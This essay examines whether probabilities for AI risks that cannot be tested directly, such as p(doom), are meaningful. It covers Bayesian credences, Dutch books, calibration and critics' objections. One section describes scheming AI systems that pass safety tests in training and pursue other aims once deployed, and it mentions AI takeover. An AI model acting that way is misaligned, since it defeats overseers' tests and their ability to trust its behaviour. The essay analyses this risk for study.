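# Stating probabilities for AI risks that cannot be tested directly: arguments, evidence and alternatives

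## What a probability means when the event cannot be tested

"I think there is a 10% chance that AI kills everyone" gives a probability for an event that has never happened and that nobody would survive to check. Researchers, executives and forecasters state probabilities for several AI risks, including human extinction and a trained model that only pretends to share its developers' aims. They usually use probability in the Bayesian sense, as a measure of how confident someone is, which changes as evidence comes in. Critics object that the numbers mislead because no experiment or record of past cases supports them.

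The example resembles a real one. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (research on making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend) at the AI company Anthropic, wrote that AI could kill all humans. TechSpot quoted the next sentence of his post, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." McGreevy (2026) reported the same post at Fox Business under the headline *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'*. The headline omits "I personally think" and attaches the 10% to AI itself, as one might say that a die has a one-in-six chance of landing on four. The two wordings express different senses of probability.

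### Frequency, model output or credence

Every sense of probability follows the same arithmetic. Probabilities lie between 0 and 1, a certainty gets 1, and the probability that either of two incompatible events happens is the sum of their probabilities. These axioms barely constrain which number a given claim should start with. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) makes this point before turning to the rival accounts of where the numbers come from.

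On the frequency account, a 10% probability of disaster means that one in ten past cases of some kind ended in disaster. Those past cases are called the reference class. This works well for insurers but badly for single events. If someone tosses a coin exactly once, the frequency of heads is either 0 or 1, whatever the coin's bias, and if nobody ever tosses it, there is no frequency at all. Extinction by AI, like the untossed coin, has no past cases to count. A forecaster can widen the class to all powerful new technologies, or to all species that met a more capable rival, but the frequency differs from class to class. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a man's chance of living to 80, which differs according to whether one counts males, non-smokers, or philosophy professors with two vowels in their surname. Richard von Mises, one of the main frequency theorists,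 accepted this and held that the phrase "probability of death", applied to a single person, "has no meaning at all".

When there are no past cases to count, an analyst can still use a model to estimate a probability. The analyst breaks the path to disaster into steps, gives each step a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones have happened, and multiplies them. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist and Turing Award winner, arrived at about 20% for a catastrophic outcome in 2023. His inputs included a 50% probability that AI would reach human-level capabilities within a decade and a better-than-even probability that AI, or people using it, would turn the technology against humanity. Those two multiply to more than 25%, so something else in his reasoning must have lowered the estimate. Even if the multiplication is correct, the result is no more reliable than the inputs, which in this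 case were Bengio's own judgements.

Hubinger was using the remaining sense of probability, a credence, which is a person's degree of belief in a claim, written as a number from 0 to 1. Arbital's *Interpretations of "probability"* illustrates this with someone who flips a coin and slaps it against a wrist. The coin has already landed, so "50% heads" describes the speaker's ignorance rather than the coin.

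Philosophers have traditionally measured credences by bets. A 10% credence in an event means that the person would either buy or sell, for 10p, a bet that pays £1 if the event happens. This definition works poorly for extinction, because the winner could not spend the money. The usual solution is to ask what price the person considers fair, whether or not anyone places the bet. It also helps to compare the credence with a familiar gamble, as *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (Wilson, Kang and colleagues, 2026) suggests. Someone with a 10% credence in extinction is as confident of it as of drawing the one red ball from an urn of ten, and slightly less confident of it than of getting three heads in a row.

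Orthodox Bayesians give people a great deal of freedom in choosing their credences. They require credences to obey the probability axioms, because anyone whose betting prices violate the axioms will accept a set of bets that is certain to lose money overall. They also require a rule for learning from evidence. Within those limits, a credence of 0.1% in human extinction from AI is as permissible as one of 90%. Other philosophers hold that a body of evidence supports a claim to some objective degree, and that a person's credence should match that degree.

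### Bayes' rule in odds form

The rule for learning needs three terms. The prior is the probability someone gives to a claim before taking a stated piece of evidence into account, and the posterior is the probability after doing so. The likelihood ratio is how probable the evidence is if the claim is true, divided by how probable it is if the claim is false. Bayes' rule connects them most simply when one writes probabilities as odds, that is, the probability that the claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

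posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Deeks and Altman (2004), in *Diagnostic tests 4*, treat a patient's smoking history as a test for obstructive airway disease. In the study they use, 42 of 148 patients with the disease (28.4%) had smoked at least 40 pack-years (packs a day times years of smoking), compared with 2 of 144 patients without it (1.4%). The likelihood ratio is therefore about 20. Suppose a doctor gives a new patient a 10% prior probability of having the disease, based on symptoms alone, and then learns that the patient has smoked at least 40 pack-years. The prior odds are 0.1/0.9, or 0.11. Multiplying by 20 gives posterior odds of about 2.2, and dividing 2.2 by 3.2 (the odds plus one) gives a probability of 69%.

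In the same study, 16.9% of patients with the disease had smoked between 20 and 40 pack-years, compared with 16.7% of those without it. The likelihood ratio is 1.01. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds by this ratio, so the observation barely changes them. A ratio of exactly 1 would leave any prior unchanged.

| Prior | Prior odds | Posterior if the likelihood ratio is 20 | Posterior if the likelihood ratio is 1 |
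|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01 | 17% | 1% |
| 10% | 0.11 | 69% | 10% |
| 50% | 1 | 95% | 50% |

Two people who start with probabilities of 1% and 50% can both apply Bayes' rule correctly to the same evidence and still end far apart. If the evidence has a likelihood ratio of 1, neither probability changes, however much of it they collect.

The doctor has two advantages. The first is a prior based on data. In *Diagnostic tests performance indices*, Habibzadeh (2025) uses the prevalence of the disease, which is a frequency, as the prior when nothing else is known about the patient. Habibzadeh adds that a general practitioner and a cardiologist will read the same blood test for a heart attack differently because heart attacks are not equally common in their clinics. The second advantage is a likelihood ratio measured on 292 patients whose true condition was known. Even that measurement is rough,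 because only two healthy patients had smoked so heavily. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 5 to 83, which would put the posterior for the patient with a 10% prior anywhere from 36% to 90%.

### Kinds of uncertainty

Risk analysts distinguish two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the world, as with the next roll of a fair die, and further study does not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, and study can reduce it. Uncertainty about the covered coin is purely epistemic, since lifting the hand ends it. Wilson and colleagues note that frequencies describe aleatoric uncertainty but are insufficient for epistemic uncertainty, which is why risk scientists often use subjective probabilities for the latter. Some prefer ranges of probabilities or belief functions, which record the weight of evidence for a claim separately from the evidence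 against it.

Uncertainty about human extinction from AI is largely epistemic. People do not know how hard it is to align a very capable system, or how governments would respond to a serious accident, and a 10% credence mostly reflects this kind of ignorance. The chance of drawing a losing ticket in a well-understood lottery where one ticket in ten loses is also 10%, so the figure alone does not distinguish ignorance from known odds.

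Knightian uncertainty is a narrower idea, meaning uncertainty for which no well-grounded probability is available. It is named after the economist Frank Knight, who in 1921 distinguished measurable risks from unmeasurable uncertainties. The covered coin does not qualify, because everything known about coins supports 50%. Whether human extinction from AI qualifies is one of the main points in dispute.

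### What makes a risk hard to test

A risk is hard to test if no observation available before the harm occurs would settle how probable the harm is. Such observations may still provide some evidence about that probability.

One obstacle is that human extinction can happen at most once, so no forecaster can build up a record of predicting it. Being unrepeatable is a fairly mild obstacle on its own. Each presidential election is unrepeatable too, but a forecaster who covers many of them builds up a record, and anyone can check whether the candidates given a 70% chance won about 70% of the time.

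Extinction would also leave no one to check the forecast. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) defines existential risks as threats from which humanity could never recover its full potential, which makes learning from the failure impossible by definition. Survival would provide little evidence about which forecast was right. Suppose one forecaster gives a 10% probability of extinction within a decade, another gives 1%, and the decade passes safely. The first gave survival 90% and the second 99%, a likelihood ratio of 0.91. Someone who initially thought the two forecasters equally likely to have the right number would now favour the second by 52 to 48.

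The remaining obstacle is that evidence from before the event may be weak, because a system may behave differently when its developers test it. This problem can arise for harms much smaller than extinction. Grey and Segerie describe systems that appear aligned during training and reveal other priorities once deployed with sufficient capability. A scheming system does this deliberately, behaving well in training so that it can pursue other aims later. Suppose that an honest system would pass a certain safety test 99% of the time and a scheming one 95% of the time. A pass then has a likelihood ratio of 0.96 for scheming, and a 10% prior probability of scheming falls to 9.6%. If the schemer passes exactly as often as the honest system, the ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 10%. The 95% is also an assumption. Deeks and Altman's ratio came from patients whose disease status was known, but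 no method yet sorts advanced AI systems into schemers and non-schemers with similar confidence.

Other AI risks have parts that people can test. Capabilities are the clearest case, because a developer can give a system a task and see whether it succeeds. Forecasts of capabilities can also be checked. In mid-2021 the machine learning professor Jacob Steinhardt ran a contest in which forecasters predicted the best score on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, by June 2022. They expected 12.7%, as Grey and Segerie recount, but the actual figure was 50.3%, which showed within a year that the forecast had been far too low.

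Many risks combine the two. For an attack with an engineered pathogen, testers can measure how much a model helps a novice with laboratory planning, but they cannot measure in the same way how many people would attempt an attack or whether public health systems would contain it. A good capability test reduces uncertainty about one factor in the estimate, while the others still depend on judgement. The test reduces that uncertainty less if the model can hide its abilities.

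### The event and the deadline in p(doom)

P(doom) is an informal name for the probability a person assigns to AI causing human extinction or a comparable disaster. Grey and Segerie find no standard method for estimating it, and published figures run from 0% to above 99%. The figures vary partly because people disagree about the world and partly because they are answering different questions.

People who give a probability of AI "doom" don't always mean the same event. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), the word is a catch-all for paths ranging from people using AI as a weapon to systems escaping human control. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whose work underlies much of modern AI, has put the probability of extinction at 10% to 20%. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a 25% probability that things would go "really, really badly", which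 might or might not include extinction.

Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI, gives quite different probabilities depending on how the event is defined. Fortune's *OpenAI's former top safety researcher says there's a '10 to 20% chance'* (2023) reports his estimate for an AI takeover in which many or most humans die. Grey and Segerie list him at 46%, a figure that covers any way in which humanity irreversibly spoils its future within ten years of building powerful AI. The two figures are consistent, since the probability axioms require that an event be no more probable than a wider event that contains it.

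Speakers also use different deadlines, and many give none. If the risk stayed constant, 10% per decade would add up to 65% over a century, while 10% per century would amount to about 1% per decade. Even if the risk isn't constant, "10%" is hard to interpret without a date. Start dates differ too, since Christiano's ten years begin when someone builds powerful AI, whereas Hubinger's decade began in September 2026.

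Some figures also carry a condition. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the UK government's AI safety institute, gave 50% in October 2026 on the condition that someone creates superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. A listener who accepts that figure but thinks superintelligence is only 20% likely, and sees no danger without it, would report a p(doom) of 10%. One person may also have two numbers at once. In 2024 Hinton gave more than 50% as his independent impression, and 10% to 20% after taking other people's opinions into account.

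### Holding a number, stating it and acting on it

Disputes over these figures tend to conflate three questions: whether a person should hold a numerical credence about a hard-to-test risk at all, whether someone who holds one should state it publicly, and whether a government or company should base policy on it. Answering yes to one does not commit anyone to answering yes to the others.

The September 2026 dispute was partly about the difference between holding a probability and stating it publicly. Hubinger was replying to Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had just resigned. Coxon alleged, in a post that AfroTech reproduced, that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" while expressing fear in private. Whether or not that is fair to them, a credence needs only to fit what its holder knows, but anyone who states it publicly also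 has to consider how others will understand it. Axios observed that a 10% p(doom) can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty inside a laboratory, while people outside compare it with the risk they would accept from a plane or a drug.

Policy decisions also depend on the losses from acting and from failing to act, and on who would bear them. Some rules need a number, such as one that permits a technology only if the yearly probability of disaster stays below a fixed limit. The ban on superintelligence that Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed does not. A colleague who votes for it might put the probability of disaster at 2% or at 50%, or might decline to give a number.

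## Arguments for stating a number

The axioms of probability constrain only the numbers that people give, so someone who declines to give a probability of extinction from AI does not violate them. Anyone who wants more people to state numbers therefore needs a further argument, and the oldest one is about betting.

### Bets that lose whatever happens

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* gives the example of someone who is 51% confident that a claim is true and also 51% confident that it is false. This person will pay 51 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the claim is true, and another 51 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it is false. Exactly one ticket will pay, so the buyer spends $1.02 to receive $1. Philosophers call a set of bets that is guaranteed to lose money a Dutch book.

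People who give several probabilities for AI disasters can fall into the same trap. A forecaster might give a 20% chance to an AI takeover that kills most people, but only a 10% chance to AI permanently ruining humanity's future in any way, including through such a takeover. A bookmaker then sells the forecaster a ticket that pays £1 if the takeover happens, for 20p, and buys from the forecaster a ticket that pays £1 if any kind of ruin happens, for 10p. The forecaster considers both prices fair.

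| What happens | Takeover ticket (bought for 20p) | Any-ruin ticket (sold for 10p) | Forecaster's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover | +80p | −90p | −10p |
| Some other ruin | −20p | −90p | −£1.10 |
| Neither | −20p | +10p | −10p |

Every violation of the probability axioms allows a set of bets like this one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lehman and Kemeny independently showed in 1955 that prices obeying the axioms are safe from a Dutch book. Both results concern only whether a person's credences are consistent with one another, not whether they match the world, so orthodox Bayesians can permit either 0.1% or 90%.

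An inconsistent person can easily avoid the guaranteed loss by refusing the bets. The philosopher Alan Hájek raised a further difficulty. If a bookmaker took the other side of each bet, the inconsistent person would be guaranteed a profit, and if a possible guaranteed loss counts against inconsistency, a possible guaranteed gain should count in its favour. Hájek's solution is to assume that people accept bets they consider better than fair, as well as fair ones. Consistent people can then make guaranteed gains too, so inconsistency has no advantage that offsets its losses.

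Frank Ramsey, who started this line of argument in the 1920s, probably used the bets only to illustrate the inconsistency. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes him as writing that an inconsistent person's choice "would depend on the precise form in which the options were offered him". The forecaster in the table makes a mistake, even if nobody ever offers a bet, by valuing a ticket on the takeover above a ticket that pays in all the same cases and in others too.

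Ramsey's version still assumes that credences translate into prices, which isn't always true. A man with $4 who needs $2 for the bus might accept either of two $2 bets but sensibly refuse to take both. Nobody can be perfectly consistent either, because that requires complete confidence in every logical truth. Someone who hasn't heard that Fermat's Last Theorem was proved, and is only 80% sure it is true, is inconsistent by this standard.

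In *Critical Rationalism and Bayesian Epistemology*, Vaden Masrani, a machine learning researcher and critic of the Bayesian approach, dismisses Dutch books because they apply to idealised rational agents and people are not rational. This is a weak objection to consistency, since people who are bad at arithmetic should still want their bills to be correct. It works better against the idea that everyone already has numerical credences. The Dutch book argument gives people a reason to fix numbers that conflict, but no reason to produce a number in the first place, because a person without a number sets no betting prices for a bookmaker to exploit.

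### Choices that imply a probability

A person who states no probability still has to act. Holden Karnofsky, in *Bayesian Mindset*, considers a traveller deciding whether to pay $10 for insurance that would refund a $500 airfare. The insurance is worth $5 if the chance of needing it is 1%, and $10 if the chance is 2%, so the traveller should buy it only if the chance is above 2%. A traveller who refuses it without thinking about probabilities therefore acts as if the chance were below 2%. By the same reasoning, a government that will not pay a given cost to avoid an AI disaster acts as if the risk were below some level, even if its ministers insist that nobody can put a number on it.

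Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, points to a large family of theorems behind this idea. Roughly, either people choose as if they had assigned a probability and a value to every outcome and picked the option with the best average value, or their choices have some odd feature, such as choosing vanilla over chocolate but switching to chocolate on hearing that strawberry is also available. The theorems don't require anyone to write the numbers down. Karnofsky thinks real people probably don't choose even as if they had such numbers, which makes it harder to infer someone's credence from their behaviour.

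A bigger problem is that a choice reflects both a probability and a value. The traveller who refuses insurance may think there is a 4% chance of needing it but value the refund at only $200, which makes the policy worth $8. Or they may expect the insurer not to pay. A legislator who votes against an AI safety bill might put the risk of disaster at 30% but consider the bill useless.

Karnofsky would take this as a reason to write down probabilities and values separately. He describes a debate in the US House of Representatives on a spending bill, in which one side talks about families in need and the other about the wages of future generations. Listeners cannot tell whether the two sides disagree about what the bill will do or about whom they want to help. If each side gave probabilities for the economic effects, listeners would know. This argument is better than the claim that everyone who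 acts has an unstated probability, because it depends only on the numbers being useful to the people in the debate.

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, argues for the stronger claim with a story that Masrani quotes at length. NASA warns the President that a saucer-shaped craft will land within a day. The President has no model of alien contact, so refuses to decide anything. Alexander writes that a real President would put the military on alert and leave the banana plantations alone, which implies believing that the aliens are more likely to attack than to ask for bananas.

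Masrani replies that the President would think of some options, criticise them, collect more criticism from advisers and keep the options that survived. When a friend was deciding whether to quit a job, Masrani similarly asked about going part-time or taking leave, rather than comparing the value of quitting with the value of staying. He is right that new options matter a great deal and that calculation doesn't generate them. But his President rejects the banana alert because it "won't accomplish anything", which is a judgement about what is likely. The story supports ranking some outcomes as more probable than others, but not giving one a figure as precise as 17%.

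### Ignorance as a reason for calm

People who refuse to estimate a risk sometimes end up ignoring it. Alexander describes a "safe uncertainty fallacy", in which people reason that because nobody has any idea what will happen, it will be fine. He was responding to the economist Tyler Cowen, who had written that no one foresaw the effects of the printing press or of fossil fuels, that extinction from AI is a "distant possibility" like every other imagined future, and that "we should take the plunge".

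Alexander's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* (2023) uses an alien starship, a hundred miles long and on its way to Earth, as a test case. Nobody would know what to expect, and few people would find that reassuring. Alexander then tries three ways of repairing Cowen's reasoning.

One way to repair the argument is to appeal to past frequency. None of the about a hundred major inventions since the start of agriculture has wiped out humanity, so the next one probably won't either. Alexander answers with another reference class. On perhaps a dozen occasions, an ancestral human species gave rise to a cleverer one, and by his account the cleverer species wiped out its predecessor every time. The first class gives a rate near 0% and the second near 100%, and choosing between them takes as much argument as estimating the risk directly.

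Another repair treats extinction as one of a hundred equally likely futures and gives it a probability of 1%. But anyone can lower that figure by listing more futures, such as the aliens wanting to study us or buy uranium, and a longer list doesn't make the ship any safer. The last repair assumes that anything unproven has probability zero. Alexander compares this to early assurances that there was no evidence the new coronavirus could spread between people, which were given before anyone had studied the question.

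Cowen could make a more sensible argument than the fallacy that ignorance is safe. He notes that going ahead with fire was good on balance, despite the burning, and one could use that record to defend a general habit of going ahead with new technology. This argument rests on experience, though Alexander's reply about rival reference classes still applies to it.

Ignorance isn't evidence of danger either. Alexander holds that someone with no information about a claim should give it a probability of 50%. This applies the principle of indifference, the rule that possibilities get equal probability when nothing favours one of them. The weakness of this position is that the answer depends on how the possibilities are divided, which is the same objection Alexander made about the hundred futures. The rule gives a 50% chance that AI will destroy the world if the only other possibility is that it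 won't, but a 33% chance if the possibilities are that AI will destroy the world, impoverish it or enrich it.

Alexander's argument doesn't depend on the 50% figure, because he also says that nobody is that ignorant about AI. In his view, people know that most technologies don't destroy the world, and that AI is more likely to do so than a new way of cracking walnuts. His own estimate in 2023 was 33%. He says he reached it after thinking about the question a great deal, but his post is an argument against Cowen and doesn't include a derivation.

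### What "unlikely" hides

Alexander's main defence of numbers is that they are clearer than words. His *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* (2024) gives the example of a team of engineers who report that people are very unlikely to reach Mars by 2050. The same phrase applies to reaching Pluto or the Andromeda galaxy by then, though the chances obviously differ. The team could invent more phrases, such as "extraordinarily unlikely bordering on impossible", and explain how they rank, or it could say 5%. A space agency might well plan differently for 5% and for 25%, though both are "unlikely". Experiments support him in one respect, since they show that readers attach very different numbers to the same phrase.

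Alexander answers the usual objection, that a number suggests more knowledge than the speaker has, by arguing that a probability isn't meant to measure knowledge. The probability of heads is 50% for a fair coin, and also for a coin you know is biased if you don't know which way. Similarly, "no" is the right answer to whether vaccines cause autism, because dozens of good studies support it, and to whether drinking monkey blood causes autism, because nobody has suggested that it does. A listener who wants to know how much evidence supports an answer can ask.

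That is fair in a conversation, but a reader who sees only "10%" in a headline has nobody to ask. Karnofsky identifies one kind of figure that can badly mislead, which he calls a modesty probability. Someone who finds an outcome almost impossible says 1% or 10% anyway, "just because who knows", because going lower feels arrogant. Someone else may give the same 10% after months of study and mean it. Words would probably have distinguished these two views better than the number does.

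Stating a number is more useful when people's estimates are further apart. The host of Doom Debates, an interview show about AI risk, asks every guest for a p(doom) and reckons that the answer gives about one bit of useful information, equivalent to a yes-or-no answer on whether the guest's figure is between 10% and 90%. The host agrees that arguing over 30% or 70% would waste everyone's time when all the people involved are within that range. But more than a third of the guests either give a figure outside it, such as 0.1%, or dispute the idea of giving one.

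In one debate, the physicist Max Tegmark put the risk at more than 90% and the policy analyst Dean Ball put it at less than 0.1%. The host found that this difference explained most of their disagreement about policy. In odds, the two estimates differ by a factor of about 9,000 or more (9 compared with about 0.001). Moving someone from Ball's estimate to Tegmark's would take slightly more than three independent pieces of evidence as strong as the heavy smoking history, which has a likelihood ratio of 20. If both men had said only that they took the risk seriously but were uncertain, a listener could have missed the difference.

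The host's argument supports giving rough numbers, but Alexander defends more precise ones. He cites research finding that when top forecasters said 23%, the events happened closer to 23% of the time than 20%, so the second digit was informative. Those forecasts were about questions whose answers later became known, and nobody has shown that the second digit of a p(doom) is informative too.

### Keeping score

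People can score stated probabilities afterwards and track how they change. Karnofsky finds his credences by imagining a betting ticket that pays $100 if the event happens. He would never pay $80 for a ticket on fully self-driving cars being on sale by 2030, and would never sell it for $20, so he puts his credence between 20% and 80% and settles provisionally on the midpoint, 50%. He would want research before narrowing the range. GiveWell's *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty* adds that this exercise works poorly for extreme probabilities. At one in 10,000 the ticket is worth a penny, and few people have a feel for the difference between a penny and a tenth of one.

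With enough such numbers, anyone can check whether the forecaster is calibrated, meaning that events given an 80% chance happen about 80% of the time. Alexander publishes his predictions every year. In 2019 he gave 37 of them an 80% chance, and 31 came true. Karnofsky reports that most people begin badly overconfident and that training corrects this surprisingly quickly.

Molly Hickman's *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024) applies the argument to AI. Hickman, a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, was replying to *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, in which Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued, among other things, that nobody can measure a forecaster's skill at predicting events this rare. Her example of a useful number is the site's forecast of whether Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023. The forecasters' combined figure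 was 34% on 15 December 2021 and 45% by 28 January, then jumped to 70% on 11 February. Russia invaded on 24 February. Over the same weeks, news readers had to reconcile a headline that Moscow probably wouldn't move, President Biden's statement that an invasion was a "distinct possibility", and another headline that Russia would not invade.

A common way to score a forecast is to square its distance from the outcome, with an event that happened counted as 1. Lower scores are better. The crowd's December forecast scores 0.44 and its February forecast 0.09. Answering 50% throughout would have scored 0.25, which is better than the December forecast. One question is weak evidence of skill, but because the forecasters stated numbers, anyone can calculate their scores.

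Forecasts of extinction can't be tested directly, so Hickman suggests checking forecasters on shorter-term questions about AI. Perhaps we should trust people less when they call AI hype if the pace of progress consistently surprises them, and forecasters who keep getting it right probably understand something about the mechanism. This is reasonable but limited. Predicting next year's benchmark scores tests whether a person understands how fast capabilities grow. It doesn't test whether they can judge if a very capable system would turn on people, and two forecasters with equally excellent records on benchmarks can still disagree about that by a factor of a hundred. Hickman concedes that much of the disagreement about extinction from AI comes from differences in worldview, and thinks policymakers should care more about the warning signs that forecasters identify than about the spread of their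 p(doom) estimates.

Hickman also values numbers because people can update them in response to news. She imagines a sceptic who puts existential risk from AI at one in a million and a worrier who puts it at 10%. Both agree that an AI-enabled cyberattack that cut off power across the United States for a day would increase their concern. After such an attack, the sceptic, who had given it a 1% chance, would raise the estimate of existential risk to one in a thousand, while the worrier, who had given it an 80% chance, would go up to 10.2%.

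The sceptic's probabilities are inconsistent. Hickman calls the change tenfold, but going from one in a million to one in a thousand is a thousandfold change. Someone who gives the attack a 1% chance, and would give catastrophe a one in a thousand chance after it, must put the overall risk of catastrophe at one in 100,000 or more. A bookmaker could profit from anyone who also put the overall risk at one in a million. A tenfold change, to one in 100,000, would have been consistent. The mistake helps Hickman's argument, because nobody could have caught it if the sceptic had moved from "negligible" to "slightly worrying".

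### Credences and measured frequencies

Masrani has a more basic objection, which comes from critical rationalism, Karl Popper's view that knowledge grows when people guess at explanations and criticise them. He works on Bayesian methods and accepts Bayes' rule when it is applied to data. But he argues in *Probabilities Without Measurements* that Bayesians who run out of data can replace it with beliefs and keep calculating. The results look like measured frequencies, and people compare them as if they were.

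Masrani's example is the philosopher Toby Ord, who starts from an expert view that AI has about a one in two chance of outperforming humans at almost every task within a century. Masrani imagines replying that he is also an expert, has read the literature, and puts the chance at 0.00001%. A heckler then offers a number a thousand times larger than Ord's, which is too large to be a probability. Nobody learns anything from this exchange, but if Ord had given his reasons, the others could have criticized them.

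Alexander answers that a number summarises reasons and is not meant to replace them. He compares reporting that Yoshua Bengio's p(doom) is 20% to reporting that climatologists believe in global warming. From either report, you learn that knowledgeable people have found some arguments convincing, and you can go and read those arguments. The comparison is too generous to p(doom), though. Climatologists' opinion is good evidence for an outsider because they agree with one another, but p(doom)s vary enormously, so an outsider who hears only Bengio's number learns what he believes and little about the risk itself.

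Masrani thinks this is true of all such numbers, including the successful ones. He accepts that Alexander is well calibrated but points out that a pub quiz could have shown this in an evening rather than a year, if Alexander had given his confidence in a few hundred answers about history and geography. In Masrani's view, both methods test how far to trust Alexander's feeling of certainty and tell us nothing about the chance of the event he is predicting.

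Alexander finds this distinction pointless. He argues that when Samotsvety, a team of leading forecasters, estimates a 17% chance that a president will be impeached, an oil trader who relies on the figure will do better over the years than one who picks numbers at random. If someone insists that the figure isn't really the chance of impeachment, Alexander offers to call it a "shmrobability" and use it in the same way. Masrani and Ben Chugg replied to all five arguments in his post in a 2024 podcast episode, *Contra Scott Alexander on Probability*.

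Each side is right about a different set of questions. A calibration record is a fact about the forecaster, as Masrani says, but the oil trader can still use it, because the next political question resembles the last few hundred. Taking the frequency from the forecaster's record instead of from similar events doesn't remove the reference class problem, because someone still has to decide which past forecasts resemble the new one. Many past forecasts resemble one about impeachment, but no question that anyone has scored closely resembles human extinction from AI.

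Masrani goes further, arguing that no one can forecast events that depend on future knowledge, including superintelligent AI, in the way that astronomers forecast Halley's comet. But this argument would also rule out forecasting wars and elections, which depend on what people learn before they happen, and forecasters predict those better than chance. Masrani writes that he first decided to do nothing about AI risk, and that criticism from Alexander and others led him to drop that decision. He reached much the same practical conclusion as the people he was arguing with without using a credence.

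Karnofsky claims less for numbers than many people who use them do. He calls the Bayesian mindset an early-stage idea with "a thin track record" and says that its theory is much stronger than its practice. He also says it pushes people to neglect knowledge that is hard to state as a prediction. His example is the sense that an organisation will run into some kind of trouble if it gives an employee two bosses, because successful organisations rarely do that.

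### P(doom) as a badge

All of these arguments assume that people state the credence they hold. Some people who worry about AI have urged others to drop the term p(doom) because they think it now marks which group a speaker belongs to. A high figure shows commitment among the worried, and opponents use it to label the speaker a "doomer" and stop listening. Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar observation about the AI safety community. The same suspicion appears in one of the earliest known uses of the term, a 2010 online comment whose writer warned against getting one's p(DOOM) from an organisation that wanted donations to save the world.

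Low figures can also signal group membership, and so can statements without a figure, such as "I'm worried about AI". Betting normally exposes this kind of exaggeration. A football supporter who gives the home side a 95% chance out of loyalty will lose money if he bets at those odds every week, and his friends will notice. Betting can't expose someone who exaggerates a p(doom) in either direction, because nobody would be left to collect if extinction happened. The Doom Debates host's one bit, whether a guest's figure is above or below 10%, is also the easiest part of the answer to fake, since the guest only has to know which side their friends are on.

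## Arguments that the evidence cannot fix a number

Someone can agree that "10%" is clearer than "unlikely" and still doubt that anything supports 10% over 1% or 50%. Many critics with this doubt accept probabilities for one-off events in general. Narayanan and Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, largely agree with Alexander's defence of such probabilities. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they object that nobody can justify current estimates of the probability of extinction from AI well enough for a government to act on them. They accept that better evidence could change this, but they don't expect it to.

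### Past cases, theory and judgement

According to Narayanan and Kapoor, a forecaster has three ways to convince a sceptic: count similar past cases, derive a figure from a theory, or ask the sceptic to trust the forecaster's judgement.

Estimating a probability by counting past cases works better the more closely those cases resemble the new one. Coin tosses resemble one another almost perfectly. An insurer's estimate of a driver's risk might shift by a fifth depending on which accident records the insurer uses, but that is accurate enough for setting premiums. Close matches are harder to find for political events. The forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock points out that an analyst could treat Greece's possible exit from the euro in 2015, which looked unique, as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency. Narayanan and Kapoor consider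 close matches far harder to find for extinction from AI. People have proposed animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths as reference classes. In their view, none of these helps with the main unknowns, which are whether anyone will build superintelligent AI and whether people would lose control of it.

A good theory can supply a probability without past cases. A reader of Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong*, an essay against p(doom), gave the example of a symmetric die with 1,500 sides. We can give each side a 1 in 1,500 chance without ever having seen such a die land. Someone replied on the Cosmos Institute site that a real die with so many sides might behave more like a ball. The reader answered that 1 in 1,500 is still the best guess until someone has a reason to favour one side. The reader is right, so a lack of past cases doesn't by itself rule out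 a probability.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that evidence can support an estimate of the risk from asteroids. No one has observed an impact large enough to threaten humanity, but scientists have observed thousands of small ones. These show how the frequency of impacts falls as their energy rises, and scientists can extend the pattern to larger impacts. They can use data from nuclear weapons tests and some physics to estimate the energy at which an impact would throw up enough dust to darken the sky and destroy agriculture. The risk is the estimated frequency of impacts above that energy.

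No one has a comparable theory for AI. Some forecasters assume that human-level AI needs about as many computations as a human brain, and then estimate how many a brain performs. Even if both steps are right, they help estimate when such systems might arrive, but not whether people could control them. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) divides the risk into four component probabilities, but its authors know of no expert estimates for any of the four. They use illustrative values and decline to make a prediction.

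The remaining basis for an estimate is the forecaster's judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that this judgement also needs a basis in past cases or theory, and that calling it subjective only excuses the forecaster from explaining it. A good track record might make up for the missing explanation, but they doubt that anyone can measure forecasting skill for AI risks that cannot be tested directly.

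They also note that any forecaster who uses a model must allow for the chance that the model is wrong, which the model can't measure. This slightly weakens their contrast with asteroids, because asteroid estimates also include a guess about that chance. Suppose a model puts a risk at one in a million, but there is a one in 1,000 chance that the model is badly wrong and the risk is really 1%. The combined risk is about 11 in a million, and ten of those 11 come from the guess about the model. The remaining difference is that astronomers can keep testing their model against new impacts and orbits.

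Cosmos Institute generalizes this into a test of whether observations can correct a number. In 1662 the London merchant John Graunt used parish records to estimate that 36 of every 100 children died before their sixth birthday. If he had doubled the figure, the next year's records would have shown the error. Someone who raises a p(doom) from 5% to 7.5% after thinking of another path to disaster faces no such check. In the same essay, Cosmos Institute asks what outcome would show that a p(doom) of 30% was wrong, but no single outcome can refute a 30% chance of rain either.

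### What governments owe the people they restrict

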